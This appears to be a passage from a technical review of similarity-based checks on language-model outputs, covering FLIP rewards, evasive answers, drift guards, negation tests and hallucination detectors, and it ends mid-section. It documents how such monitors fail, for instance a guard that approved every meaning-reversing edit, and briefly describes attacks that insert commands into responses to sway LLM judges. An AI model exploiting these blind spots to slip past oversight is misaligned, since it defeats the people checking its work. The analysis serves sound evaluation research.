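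Rehman and colleagues asked only questions that the texts could answer, to avoid measuring how the scores treat refusals, which get a zero. This is fair for checking the scores under normal conditions, but it leaves out the replies that an oversight check most needs to handle.

### FLIP and its derivation

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) use the rebuilt prompt to compute a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. Their method, FLIP, is meant for small language models, which often judge responses badly. They suggest that these models are better at writing a plausible instruction than at judging whether a response follows it.

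Call the user's instruction x, the response y, the guessed instruction x′ and the reward r. Wang and colleagues assume that the guess depends only on the response, and that the reward depends only on the two instructions. The probability of a reward is then a sum over every instruction the model might guess:

p(r | x, y) = Σ p(r | x, x′) × p(x′ | y)

Nobody can add up every possible instruction, so they make two more assumptions. One guess, x*, is much more likely than guesses that differ from it substantially, and small changes in its wording barely affect the similarity. The sum then reduces to the similarity between the real instruction and the likeliest guess:

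r ≈ s(x, x*)

In practice, the model writes a single guess, and s is word F1, which works like BERTScore's F1 but counts only identical words as matches.

The derivation shows how to get from a response to a similarity score, without referring to whether the response is good. The link to quality is a separate idea, that a good response that is long and detailed should reveal the instruction behind it. Only an experiment can show how often that holds.

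### What FLIP can rank

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a scorer must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing gets 25%. They used 1,313 prompts and 13 language models ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models acted as LLM judges in three ways: rating one response at a time, comparing pairs, or choosing from all four. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of the three methods for the judges.

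| What separates the responses | FLIP | Best judging method | FLIP, usable outputs only | Best judging method, usable outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 |

FLIP was clearly good at one of the four tasks, recognizing responses that stay on topic. It was barely above chance on factual accuracy and mathematics, and slightly below chance on precise instructions. Its average of 34.5% comes mostly from the on-topic task.

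The paper's headline figure, a 79.6% improvement over LLM judges, overstates FLIP's advantage because the judges scored below chance. The main comparison counts a tie or an unreadable verdict as a mistake, and small models produce many of both. Wang and colleagues rightly argue that a developer would experience these as failures too. But when they counted only usable outputs, FLIP averaged 40.2% and the best judging method 34.3%, a relative gain of 17%. Those figures cover only the prompts each method scored, which were probably the easier ones.

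With six larger models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP's accuracy rose to 70.3% on staying on topic but stayed at 27.9% on factual correctness, and it was 26.3% on mathematics. The same models did better when they judged pairs of answers, scoring 32.9% on factual correctness and 36.1% on mathematics. This suggests that the weakness is in the method itself, and that a more capable model can't fix it just by guessing the question better.

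Models trained to score responses did far better. A 600-million-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series got 79.5% on topic, 58.0% on factual accuracy and 71.6% on mathematics, under slightly more lenient scoring. Its developers trained the series on 26 million pairs of responses with preference labels. Wang and colleagues recommend using such a model where one exists for the subject, and FLIP where there is no preference data or money for annotation.

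An example from the FLIP paper shows which factual errors the method can catch. The instruction asks for 20 animated films from the 1990s. Given a correct list, the model guesses an instruction about popular animated films from the 1990s, which scores 0.381. An incorrect list includes *Monsters, Inc.* and *Treasure Planet*, which came out in 2001 and 2002, so the model guesses a request for films from 1991 to 2005 and the score falls to 0.186.

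The error was visible because the incorrect list would have been a reasonable response to a different request. Many errors, though, leave the apparent question unchanged. A false date for the Super Bowl still answers a question about when it took place, and "yes" answers the same question as "no". The method can't detect such errors, which would explain why its accuracy on facts was so close to chance.

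The scores also don't support a fixed threshold. In another example, about reasons for and against using the atomic bomb, the good response scored 0.341 and the rejected one 0.318. But a rejected response to a physics problem scored 0.375, so no single cutoff would accept both good responses and reject both bad ones, even though FLIP could rank the responses to each prompt correctly here.

### Word overlap against embeddings

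Counting shared words worked better than comparing embeddings, even though embeddings are supposed to recognize paraphrases. Wang and colleagues tried nine ways of comparing the guessed instruction with the real one, each with four Qwen3 models. Word F1 averaged 37.4% on RewardBench2, BERTScore 36.1%, and the cosine of whole-text embeddings only 27.7%. Asking Qwen3-32B to rate the similarity gave 31.8%.

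Their explanation, based on reading examples, is that a poor response often leads to a guess that is close to the real instruction but asks for something else, such as an overview of the French Revolution instead of three of its causes. The two instructions have similar embeddings, but the missing words lower F1. Names cause the same problem. New York City and Los Angeles have similar embeddings, but an answer about one doesn't help someone asking about the other.

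This result is only limited evidence against embeddings. The whole-text embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large, a general language model not trained to compare sentences. An encoder trained on paraphrases or on questions and answers might do much better. BERTScore, the other embedding method, was only 1.3 points behind word F1. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can't assume embeddings will beat a count of shared words, which takes less compute.

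### Using FLIP to choose and train responses

FLIP also helped pick responses. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest score. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this raised accuracy from 54.0% with a single sample to 62.5%. When they skipped rebuilding the instruction and chose the response that shared the most words with the prompt, accuracy was 52.3%. On a set of general requests, FLIP raised the average quality score from 30.0 to 31.5, while direct overlap lowered it to 24.7. The gains therefore depended on rebuilding the instruction.

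They trained the model with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and averaged 62.3 across five benchmarks. Training with FLIP raised this to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on which small model wrote the guesses. Training with the same small models as judges gave 63.5 and 64.1, so FLIP's advantage was about one point. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model's score fell from 44.9 to 43.1 with the smaller FLIP scorer.

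The model did not learn to repeat the prompt, even though it was rewarded when the prompt could be rebuilt from its response. During training, the share of responses containing the full prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share repeating part of it fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. The share paraphrasing it stayed about level, going from 34.3% to 35.3%. Wang and colleagues think that restating the prompt adds little to the reward because the guessing model treats it as one more passage to summarize.

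This is encouraging, but it comes from one training setup that didn't particularly encourage copying. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they attacked the methods deliberately. To attack FLIP, they took a rejected response to each prompt and inserted a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini. To attack the judges, they inserted commands, such as an order to always choose that response. FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size, but it started well ahead, so the paraphrase may still have reduced its accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave defenses against such attacks to future work.

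### Refusals and the honey question

Wang and colleagues left RewardBench2's safety prompts out of their test because the right response to those prompts is a refusal, and FLIP favors responses that carry out the instruction. They suggest reversing the reward for such prompts, so that a response loses points if the instruction can be rebuilt from it. A developer would then have to know in advance which prompts call for a refusal. Reversing the reward would also penalize refusals that clearly state what is being refused.

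The four replies about honey show the problem with refusals and with wrong answers. The guessed questions below are invented, but each follows naturally from its reply. Word F1 follows FLIP's procedure, which ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The last column sets the score to zero for noncommittal replies, as in Ragas.

| Reply | Guessed question | Word F1 | With the zero rule |
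|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is honey safe for a baby with a cough? | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong but on topic | Can I give honey to an 8-month-old for a cough? | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Echo | Can I give my 8-month-old honey for a cough? | 1.00 | 1.00, unless flagged |
| Polite refusal | Can I give honey to my 8-month-old with a cough? | 0.82 | 0 |

Without the zero rule, the correct reply ranks last because it refers to babies under one year old and never mentions eight months. The dangerous reply repeats the age, which makes the question easy to rebuild. If the correct reply had also repeated the age, it might have scored as high as the dangerous one, but being correct would not have raised its score. An encoder would probably narrow the gap by treating "baby" and "8-month-old" as similar.

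The refusal scores 0.82 because it restates the request. A bare "I can't help with that" contains nothing about what the parent asked, so the question the model guesses would probably share almost no words with the original. Both refusals withhold the same information, but only the first would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Ragas' rule is more consistent because it treats both refusals the same, but it also ranks the refusal that sends the parent to a pediatrician below the reply that recommends honey. The rule doesn't clearly cover the echo, which contains no "I don't know" or other admission for a model to flag.

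Very short replies cause the opposite problem. "No" is a correct answer to the parent, but no model could rebuild the question from it. Wang and colleagues also excluded a set of one-word responses. They say such responses are better suited to exact matching, though that method needs a reference answer.

### Evasive answers in politics

Politicians often stay on the subject of a question without answering it. Alvarez and Morrier (2024) studied Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons by training an encoder on questions and the answers that followed. They measured an answer's quality by how easily the encoder, given only the question, could pick it out from a random set of answers. Most answers were at least moderately relevant, and far more relevant than random replies would be, but some were only weakly connected to the question.

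The measure is suited to comparing how closely answers engage with questions, but it can't establish that an answer is responsive. If a member asks about hospital waiting times and the minister praises the government's record on hospitals, the reply is easy to pick out from replies about fisheries and taxes because, as in web search, recognizing the subject is enough.

Konstantinos Thomas and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of interview answers labeled by type of evasion, and a 2026 competition called CLARITY asked teams to predict such labels automatically. One team's paper, *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), defines nine categories, and the table covers seven of them. The last column contains predictions based on the definitions, not measurements.

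| Category | What the speaker does | Probable similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Gives the information in the form requested | High |
| General | Answers without the detail requested | High |
| Partial | Gives only one part of the information | Fairly high |
| Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes a different point | Middling |
| Declining | Acknowledges the question and refuses | High if the refusal restates it |
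| Claiming ignorance | Says they don't know | High if the reply restates the question |
| Dodging | Ignores the question | Low |

On this reading, similarity should detect outright dodging and little else. A general answer is the hardest to detect because it can use all the right terms and lack only the figure or commitment the journalist wanted.

Even a classifier that reads the question and answer together makes this mistake. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) trained a DeBERTa model to tell clear replies from ambivalent ones. In one exchange from 2016, a journalist asks whether the speaker would consider a recess appointment, which bypasses the Senate, if the nominee gets no hearing. The speaker replies that there is plenty of time and he expects hearings and a vote. He never says yes or no, but the model labeled the reply clear, which the paper attributes to its confident tone and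 procedural detail. A model that rebuilt the question from this reply would probably write one about whether the nominee will get a hearing, which is similar enough to the original to get a high cosine similarity.

In another exchange, from 2006, the journalist asks for a specific target for reducing violence, and the speaker answers, "Enough for the Government to succeed." DeBERTa again labeled this a clear reply. The indirect method might do better here, because the answer doesn't mention violence and the rebuilt question would probably be about something else. But it would also give a low score to a reply of "By half", which would be the specific target the journalist asked for. DeBERTa also labeled 16 short, clear replies as ambivalent, mostly because it treated brevity as hedging.

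Longer replies make the question easier to rebuild, and many evasions are long. In *PolERo* (2026), a dataset of more than 3,500 questions and answers from Romanian politics, clear replies average 88 words, general answers 90, deflections 89 and partial answers 87. A check would therefore have about as much text to work from in these evasions as in clear replies. Dodging replies average 28 words and requests for clarification only 6. A similarity score is most likely to flag these short replies, which a journalist would hardly need help noticing.

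## Controlled tests with small edits that change the meaning

Two replies from ordinary chatbot traffic usually differ in length, wording and correctness, so it is hard to tell which difference affected their similarity score. A controlled test changes one thing at a time. A researcher writes one version of a sentence that reverses its meaning but keeps nearly all of its words, and another that keeps the meaning but replaces the words. If similarity to the original drops more for the reworded version, the score depends more on wording than on meaning.

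Frias built a test of this kind for the similarity checks that developers install in AI agents, and also ran one working drift guard on edited instructions.

### Four versions of one instruction

Frias measures similarity of wording by lexical overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The table shows this measure for four invented versions of the instruction "Do not give honey to a baby under one".

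| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Never give honey to a baby under one (overlap 0.70) | Keep honey away from infants until their first birthday (0.06) |
| Opposite meaning | Give honey to a baby under one (0.78) | Infants can safely eat honey from their first weeks (0.06) |

People don't write all four kinds equally often. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes most of the words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a lexical overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full rewrites had about 0.06. If a test set contains only those two kinds, a low score could come from a change in meaning or a change in words. Lexical overlap is then a confounder, because it varies with the property being tested and can produce the result on its own.

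Frias therefore included sentence pairs for all four cells. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses make the same claim, and the other was to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original's constraint. Each task had ten original sentences with four versions each, for 80 pairs in total. He matched the overlaps without running any of the encoders, so the choice of sentences couldn't favor any of them. He then scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders, including the exact setup from a deployed system.

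The results are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

| What the cosine had to tell apart | AUROC across the nine configurations |
|---|---|
| Similar and different wording, with meaning held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same and opposite meaning, with wording held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |
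| Full rewrites and natural reversals, with wording left to vary | 0.000 to 0.040 |

The result for wording was near-perfect partly because Frias made the overlaps very different. When he compared pairs whose overlaps differed by only about 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The results for meaning depended heavily on the encoder. The median configuration scored about 0.73 on each task, well above chance, while the deployed system's configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440. Frias also compared complete reversals with paraphrases that had the same high overlap, which is the distinction that matters most for a drift guard. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on this comparison. These figures are rough because there were so few pairs, and the margin of error for the 0.90 is 0.73 to 1.00. Only 8 of the 18 results on this comparison were clearly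 above chance.

In the last row, which uses a naive test set, every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite in 13 of 18 cases. A developer who saw only that row would conclude that embeddings get meaning backwards, even though some of the same configurations did fairly well once the wording was matched. Frias briefly made this mistake because reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 of his comparisons. When he held overlap fixed, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

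The naive comparison still matters for deployment. The balanced test measures whether an encoder can detect a reversal at all, but a deployed check has to handle whatever people and models write. If they mostly reverse instructions by changing one word and restate them by changing many, the check will have to handle that harder mix, even with a good encoder.

### The guard that approved everything

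A check also needs a threshold, and Frias found no single one that worked. For a given encoder and task, the best cutoff for pairs with similar wording differed from the best cutoff for pairs with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. He tried five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-meaning pairs accepted and the share of opposite-meaning pairs rejected. A check that approves everything gets 0.5. Across 90 combinations of encoder, threshold and task, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

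The deployed guard, with its cutoff of 0.60, caught none of 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. The edit changed "withhold" to "administer", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything Frias gave it. Its threshold was too low to reject any of the 56 edits, the lowest of which scored 0.832. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, about the same as the harmful edits. Even a cutoff chosen using the correct labels reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58.

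Some kinds of edit were much harder to catch than others. The table gives AUROCs for two sets of texts. A separate AI session, with no access to Frias's other texts or code, wrote the second set.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a duty, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Adding or removing a negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
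| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Edits that weakened a duty or changed a quantity almost always scored as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did. Embeddings did better on negation, their best-known weakness, but were still close to guessing. An agent can easily weaken a duty or change a quantity by accident when it shortens its own notes, since changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, for example, adds only one character.

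Frias found similar problems in two common software components. LlamaIndex's evaluator, at its default threshold, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A filter in LangChain, another toolkit for building applications on language models, discards documents that look redundant. In 20% to 90% of cases, it discarded the document that disagreed. Frias read four test suites for such components and found no test with two texts that share their wording but give different instructions.

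The study is small, and most of its individual results for meaning are compatible with guessing. One annotator labeled the pairs, one model generated the texts under one operator, and the texts are short software and clinical instructions. AI agents rather than independent people reviewed the claims. This guard's failure is still hard to dispute, because none of the 56 scores came near the threshold. It is much less certain how often other guards would fail on longer texts written by many people.

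### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias tried three repairs on the guard's two sets of texts. For all three, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Take lexical overlap into account as well as cosine | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together | 0.831 | 0.533 |

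Before running the test, Frias predicted that taking overlap into account would work. It did on the first set, where faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with the originals, lower on average than the harmful edits. In the second set, faithful rewrites no longer reliably had low overlap (the range was 0.06 to 0.79), and the corrected check did little better than chance. A developer who had tested the correction only on the first set would have missed this and installed the check.

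The cross-encoder was trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Its failure is more surprising, since such models handled negation in the search tests by van den Elsen and colleagues. But the second set has only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and the margin of error for this result runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a moderately useful cross-encoder could have scored this badly by chance.

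### Negation tests of encoders

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested newer encoders on a larger set of sentences. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated nearly identical in meaning and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. An encoder passed if it rated the original sentence as closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Eight encoders passed in 77% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

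In one example from Cao's test, the original sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". An encoder from the GTE family gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negated sentence 0.94. By Frias's measure, the paraphrase has a word overlap of 0.50 with the original, while adding only the word "not" would leave an overlap of 0.88. Word overlap is therefore a confounder in Cao's test too, but the encoders ranked the sentences correctly about three times in four. The result may be less extreme than in Frias's naive comparison because the overlaps, at least in this example, are much closer together.

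A harder test combines negation with opposites. The encoder has to find the one paraphrase among three sentences, for example by matching "not hot" with "cold" rather than "hot". The eight encoders averaged 58.6%, against 33% for guessing, while two older ones scored 31% and 35%. The best encoder in the study, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 81.8%. Another encoder of about that size scored 58.5%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

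Cao then gave more weight to the dimensions of the embedding that respond to negation. With weights learned from 200 examples of the harder test, the eight encoders' average rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. The embeddings evidently held information about negation that plain cosine gave little weight, as the theory of mixed embeddings would predict. But as with Frias's repairs, most of the benefit disappeared on a different kind of text. Weights learned from simple negation raised the average on the harder test by only 2.4 percentage points.

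An edit can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of a sentence of more than 40 words saying that additional funding may be available for certain grants. Adding "very well" after "may" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating a sentence from this pair gives 0.98, so the harmless addition lowers the score more than reversing the meaning does.

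### The same edits and BERTScore

BERTScore compares individual tokens, so it might detect a changed word more easily than a single embedding of the whole text would. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Its performance dropped only slightly on these pairs, and by less than that of the other scores they tried.

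Later tests were less favorable. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations in which one word reversed the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that BERTScore did poorly on many simple edits, although its score rightly stayed about the same when the text was a different correct answer. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Anschütz, Lozano and Groh retrained an encoder and a learned metric on examples of negation. Both became much more sensitive to negation and responded to other edits about as before.

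The newest test covers translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.5 to reverse the meaning of each reference and left the translation unchanged. For example, they edited a German reference that said a battery runs for about four hours to say that it has no running time. Reversing the meaning lowered BERTScore by an average of 0.011. Scrambling or deleting letters in 30% of the reference lowered it by 0.068, about six times as much, even though a reader could still understand the text.

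The drop was small but consistent. BERTScore rated the reversed reference higher in only about 5% of cases, so comparing the two versions usually identified the right one. But when a single response is judged against a fixed threshold, ordinary differences in wording can easily hide a difference of 0.011. Scores from xCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained on human ratings, also fell more for typos than for reversed meaning, so this imbalance is not unique to embedding similarity scores.

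### False answers and false alarms

Tests with edited sentences isolate a weakness, but they don't measure how many complete answers a check would get wrong. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tried to measure this for systems that look up documents and answer from them, by estimating how many faithful answers a check would flag if a developer set it to catch 95% of the false ones.

Sinha's check averages three scores: how far the answer's embedding is from the closest document, how weakly the documents support the answer's sentences according to a separate model, and how many of the answer's words have no close match in the documents. To set the threshold, Sinha scored several hundred known false answers and chose the value that 95% of them exceeded. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees that detection rate on average for new errors of the same kind, but it doesn't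 limit the false positive rate, the share of faithful answers that the check wrongly flags.

The study used four collections. For Natural Questions, Sinha created errors by pairing a document with the answer to another question on a similar topic. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) pairs correct answers with false ones from ChatGPT. *RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from various models, with errors marked by people. Sinha used 300 of these responses. WikiBio consists of 238 biographies written by GPT-3.

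| Collection | False answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | 97% | 50% |

Using cosine similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, and so did a version with OpenAI's larger embedding model.

A check that flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the errors and wrongly flag 95% of the faithful answers. The embedding check did only slightly better on RAGTruth, where it wrongly flagged 88% of the faithful answers, and slightly worse on HaluEval, where it wrongly flagged 100%. When it had to catch only about 80% of HaluEval's errors, it still flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

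The two middling results are based on few faithful answers. Sinha tested 65 from RAGTruth, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. In WikiBio, 92% of the biographies contained errors, leaving about 19 without any, so the 50% is only a rough estimate.

Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. This LLM judge wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers, though an appendix gives 11%. It caught only 67% of the errors, so its 7% isn't directly comparable with the embeddings' 100%. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% of the errors would still flag about 78% of faithful answers, far more than the judge did. But the judge missed a third of the errors, so it isn't a solution by itself. GPT-4o-mini is small and well behind current models, so a judge built today would probably do better.

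### Are HaluEval's errors real?

Sinha groups HaluEval with the "real" hallucinations, but ChatGPT made these errors on request. The HaluEval team gave it a question, the correct answer and some background, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". In one demonstration, "U.S. Highway 60" became "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and then chose the more convincing one. A separate part of HaluEval contains ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, but Sinha used the pairs of correct and false answers. The word "real" fits RAGTruth and WikiBio, whose errors arose while models were trying to do the task.

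The difference matters because text written specifically for a test can contain other clues to which answer is correct. In HaluEval, the correct answers came from people and were on average 11.6 tokens shorter than the false ones, according to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026). Choosing the shorter answer was right 95.9% of the time, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.966.

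Cosine similarity can also do very well on HaluEval. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compared each answer with the question and got an AUROC of 0.941. Sinha compared the answers with source documents instead, and many of HaluEval's correct answers are very short, such as the single word "Conservative". Such an answer may resemble a whole passage so little that the check flags it even though it is right. If so, Sinha's 100% is partly due to short answers and is not clear evidence that embeddings can't detect subtle errors. Marín's 0.941 is not clear evidence that embeddings can recognize falsehood either, because answer length alone does as well.

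This also weakens Sinha's suggestion that errors become harder to detect as models improve, which is based on comparing GPT-3's spontaneous errors with errors that ChatGPT wrote to deceive. In RAGTruth, where the errors are spontaneous, the false positive rate was 86% to 89% for all three model families.

RAGTruth is therefore the better evidence against the check, although other methods also do poorly on it. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used it to test 22 hallucination detection methods, many of which examine a model's internal activity. Every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. The best of them reached 0.91 on another collection of freely written answers, so these methods can work on some kinds of error.

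### False answers written without instructions to deceive

Marín also looked for errors without the traces that instructions leave. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, writing something plausible whenever they didn't know the answer. Marín kept each false answer within 20% of the length of a correct one. With four encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Guessing would get 50% in both cases. One person wrote all the false answers, so someone else's might be easier or harder to detect.

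That is a real signal, and it comes from prompt-response similarity with no reference answer. Marín suggests that a false answer is easier to spot when it brings in vocabulary from a neighboring subject. For example, someone might describe protein folding when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, and the two topics involve different terms. But a wrong account of the tax rules for a retirement plan can use exactly the same terms as a right one.

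The signal reversed on popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA pairs each of its 817 questions with a truthful answer and a common false one. The cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, so false answers tended to score higher than truthful ones. Marín notes that the truthful answers are longer and more hedged, while the false ones are short and direct. A similarity check may therefore penalize a chatbot for correcting a user's mistaken belief, which requires much the same kind of answer as the truthful ones here.

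Comparing answers with a trusted reference helps, but not enough to set a threshold. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models about people and compared about 128,000 answers with correct descriptions. Average similarity was 0.88 for answers that showed knowledge of the person and 0.80 for the rest, excluding refusals, but the two groups overlapped too heavily for any threshold to separate them. Some of the worst mistakes were invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names, which scored well because they described the right field.

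In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.41 on 5,000 test cases, and counting shared words had 0.42. A classifier that read the model's internal activity reached 0.86 on the same cases. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't access that activity, though the company running the model can.

### How many alarms would be false

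False positives matter much more when errors are rare. Suppose a service sends 10,000 responses and 100 of them are bad. A check with the rates that Sinha measured on RAGTruth would catch 95 of the bad ones, but it would also flag 88% of the 9,900 good ones, which is about 8,700 false alarms. Only 1.1% of the flagged responses would be bad, compared with 1% of all responses, so a reviewer would find errors hardly more often than by picking responses at random.

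The check is slightly more useful for deciding which responses to skip. It would leave about 1,190 unflagged, and only 5 of those would be bad. A reviewer could skip the unflagged ones at little risk, but would still have to read the other 88%.

Test collections can hide this problem because they contain so many errors. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 1,706 of the 5,767 responses in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, or 29.6%, contain at least one hallucination. The table applies the same detection rates to 10,000 responses at both levels. The judge's figures assume the same results as on HaluEval, 67% caught and 7% wrongly flagged.

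| Check | Share of responses that are bad | Bad ones caught | False alarms | Share of flagged responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity check | 1% | 95 | 8,712 | 1.1% |
| Similarity check | 29.6% | 2,812 | 6,195 | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 1% | 67 | 693 | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 29.6% | 1,983 | 493 | 80% |

When errors are common in the collection, almost a third of the similarity check's flags appear to be right, but random flagging would do nearly as well. When errors become rare, the judge's flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though the judge hasn't changed. If 1% of 10,000 responses are bad and a check catches 95 of those 100, then for half its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag at most 95 of the 9,900 good responses, a false positive rate just under 1%.

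## Measuring drift with embedding distance

A check that judges one response at a time can raise thousands of false alarms, but a drift monitor can collect hundreds of responses before it raises any. Random differences in wording partly cancel out in a large collection, as BERTScore's errors did when researchers averaged it over a whole translation system. How far this helps depends on what has changed, because developers use the word "drift" for three different things:

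- Users' prompts change, as when a shop's customers ask more about refunds in January. A developer can detect this by comparing embeddings of the prompts.
- The served model changes. A provider may swap in another model, store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or edit its standing instructions. A developer can send the same test prompts every day and compare the answers.
- An agent departs from its instructions or persona during a long task or conversation, although the model is the same throughout. A developer can compare its later answers with its first ones.

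If a monitor embeds only live responses, the developer can't tell whether a change in its score came from the customers, the model or the agent.

### Three calculations

The simplest measure of drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a saved answer and a later answer to the same question. Frias's guard uses the same formula.

A developer can compare two periods by averaging the embeddings from each and taking the cosine of the two averages. This ignores how the embeddings are spread out. Suppose half of last week's responses had the embedding (1, 0) and half had (0, 1), while all of this week's have (0.71, 0.71). None of last week's embeddings appear this week, but both averages point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1.

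A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of responses could have come from the same source. One widely used measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, meaning a function that scores how alike two items are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity is 0.70 between pairs of responses in the old set, 0.72 between pairs in the new set, and 0.66 between pairs drawn from both sets, then MMD² is 0.70 + 0.72 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.10. Two sets from the same source would give a result near 0.

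To test whether a distance of 0.10 is more than chance would produce, the developer pools the responses, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the distance. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003. A monitor that runs such a test every hour and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 would average more than one false alarm a day, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

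With cosine as the kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages of unit-length embeddings, so it can miss a change that leaves the average in place. With some other kernels, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Even then, the distributions of texts may differ, because different texts can have the same embedding, as *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) notes. Such tests can still work well. In that paper, a related test on embedded oncology notes detected a real difference 83% of the time and raised a false alarm about 6% of the time.

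### How a rare reversal disappears

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses flip to the opposite meaning and the rest stay the same. Suppose also that each flipped response has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, about what Frias measured when an edit changed "withhold" to "administer". With embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between the two is 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, so each flipped response's embedding moves by √0.08, or about 0.28. The average embedding then moves by at most 0.01 × 0.28, or about 0.003, and by less if the flips go in different directions.

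Chance moves the average embedding much further than the flips do. If pairs of responses from the unchanged chatbot have an average cosine similarity of 0.64, and each period contains 1,000 responses, the average embeddings of two periods will typically be about 0.027 apart. Each period would need about 90,000 responses to reduce that distance to the size of the shift from the flips.

A change in users' questions moves the average even further. If answers about refunds have a cosine of 0.2 with the shop's other answers, and their share rises from 10% to 30% each January, the average moves by about 0.25, roughly 90 times as far as the reversals move it. A threshold low enough to catch the reversals would therefore also raise an alarm every January.

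Fixed test prompts remove the effect of the users. They also let the developer compare answers one by one instead of averaging them, but a reversed answer would still score 0.96 and pass most thresholds.

### Detecting a changed model

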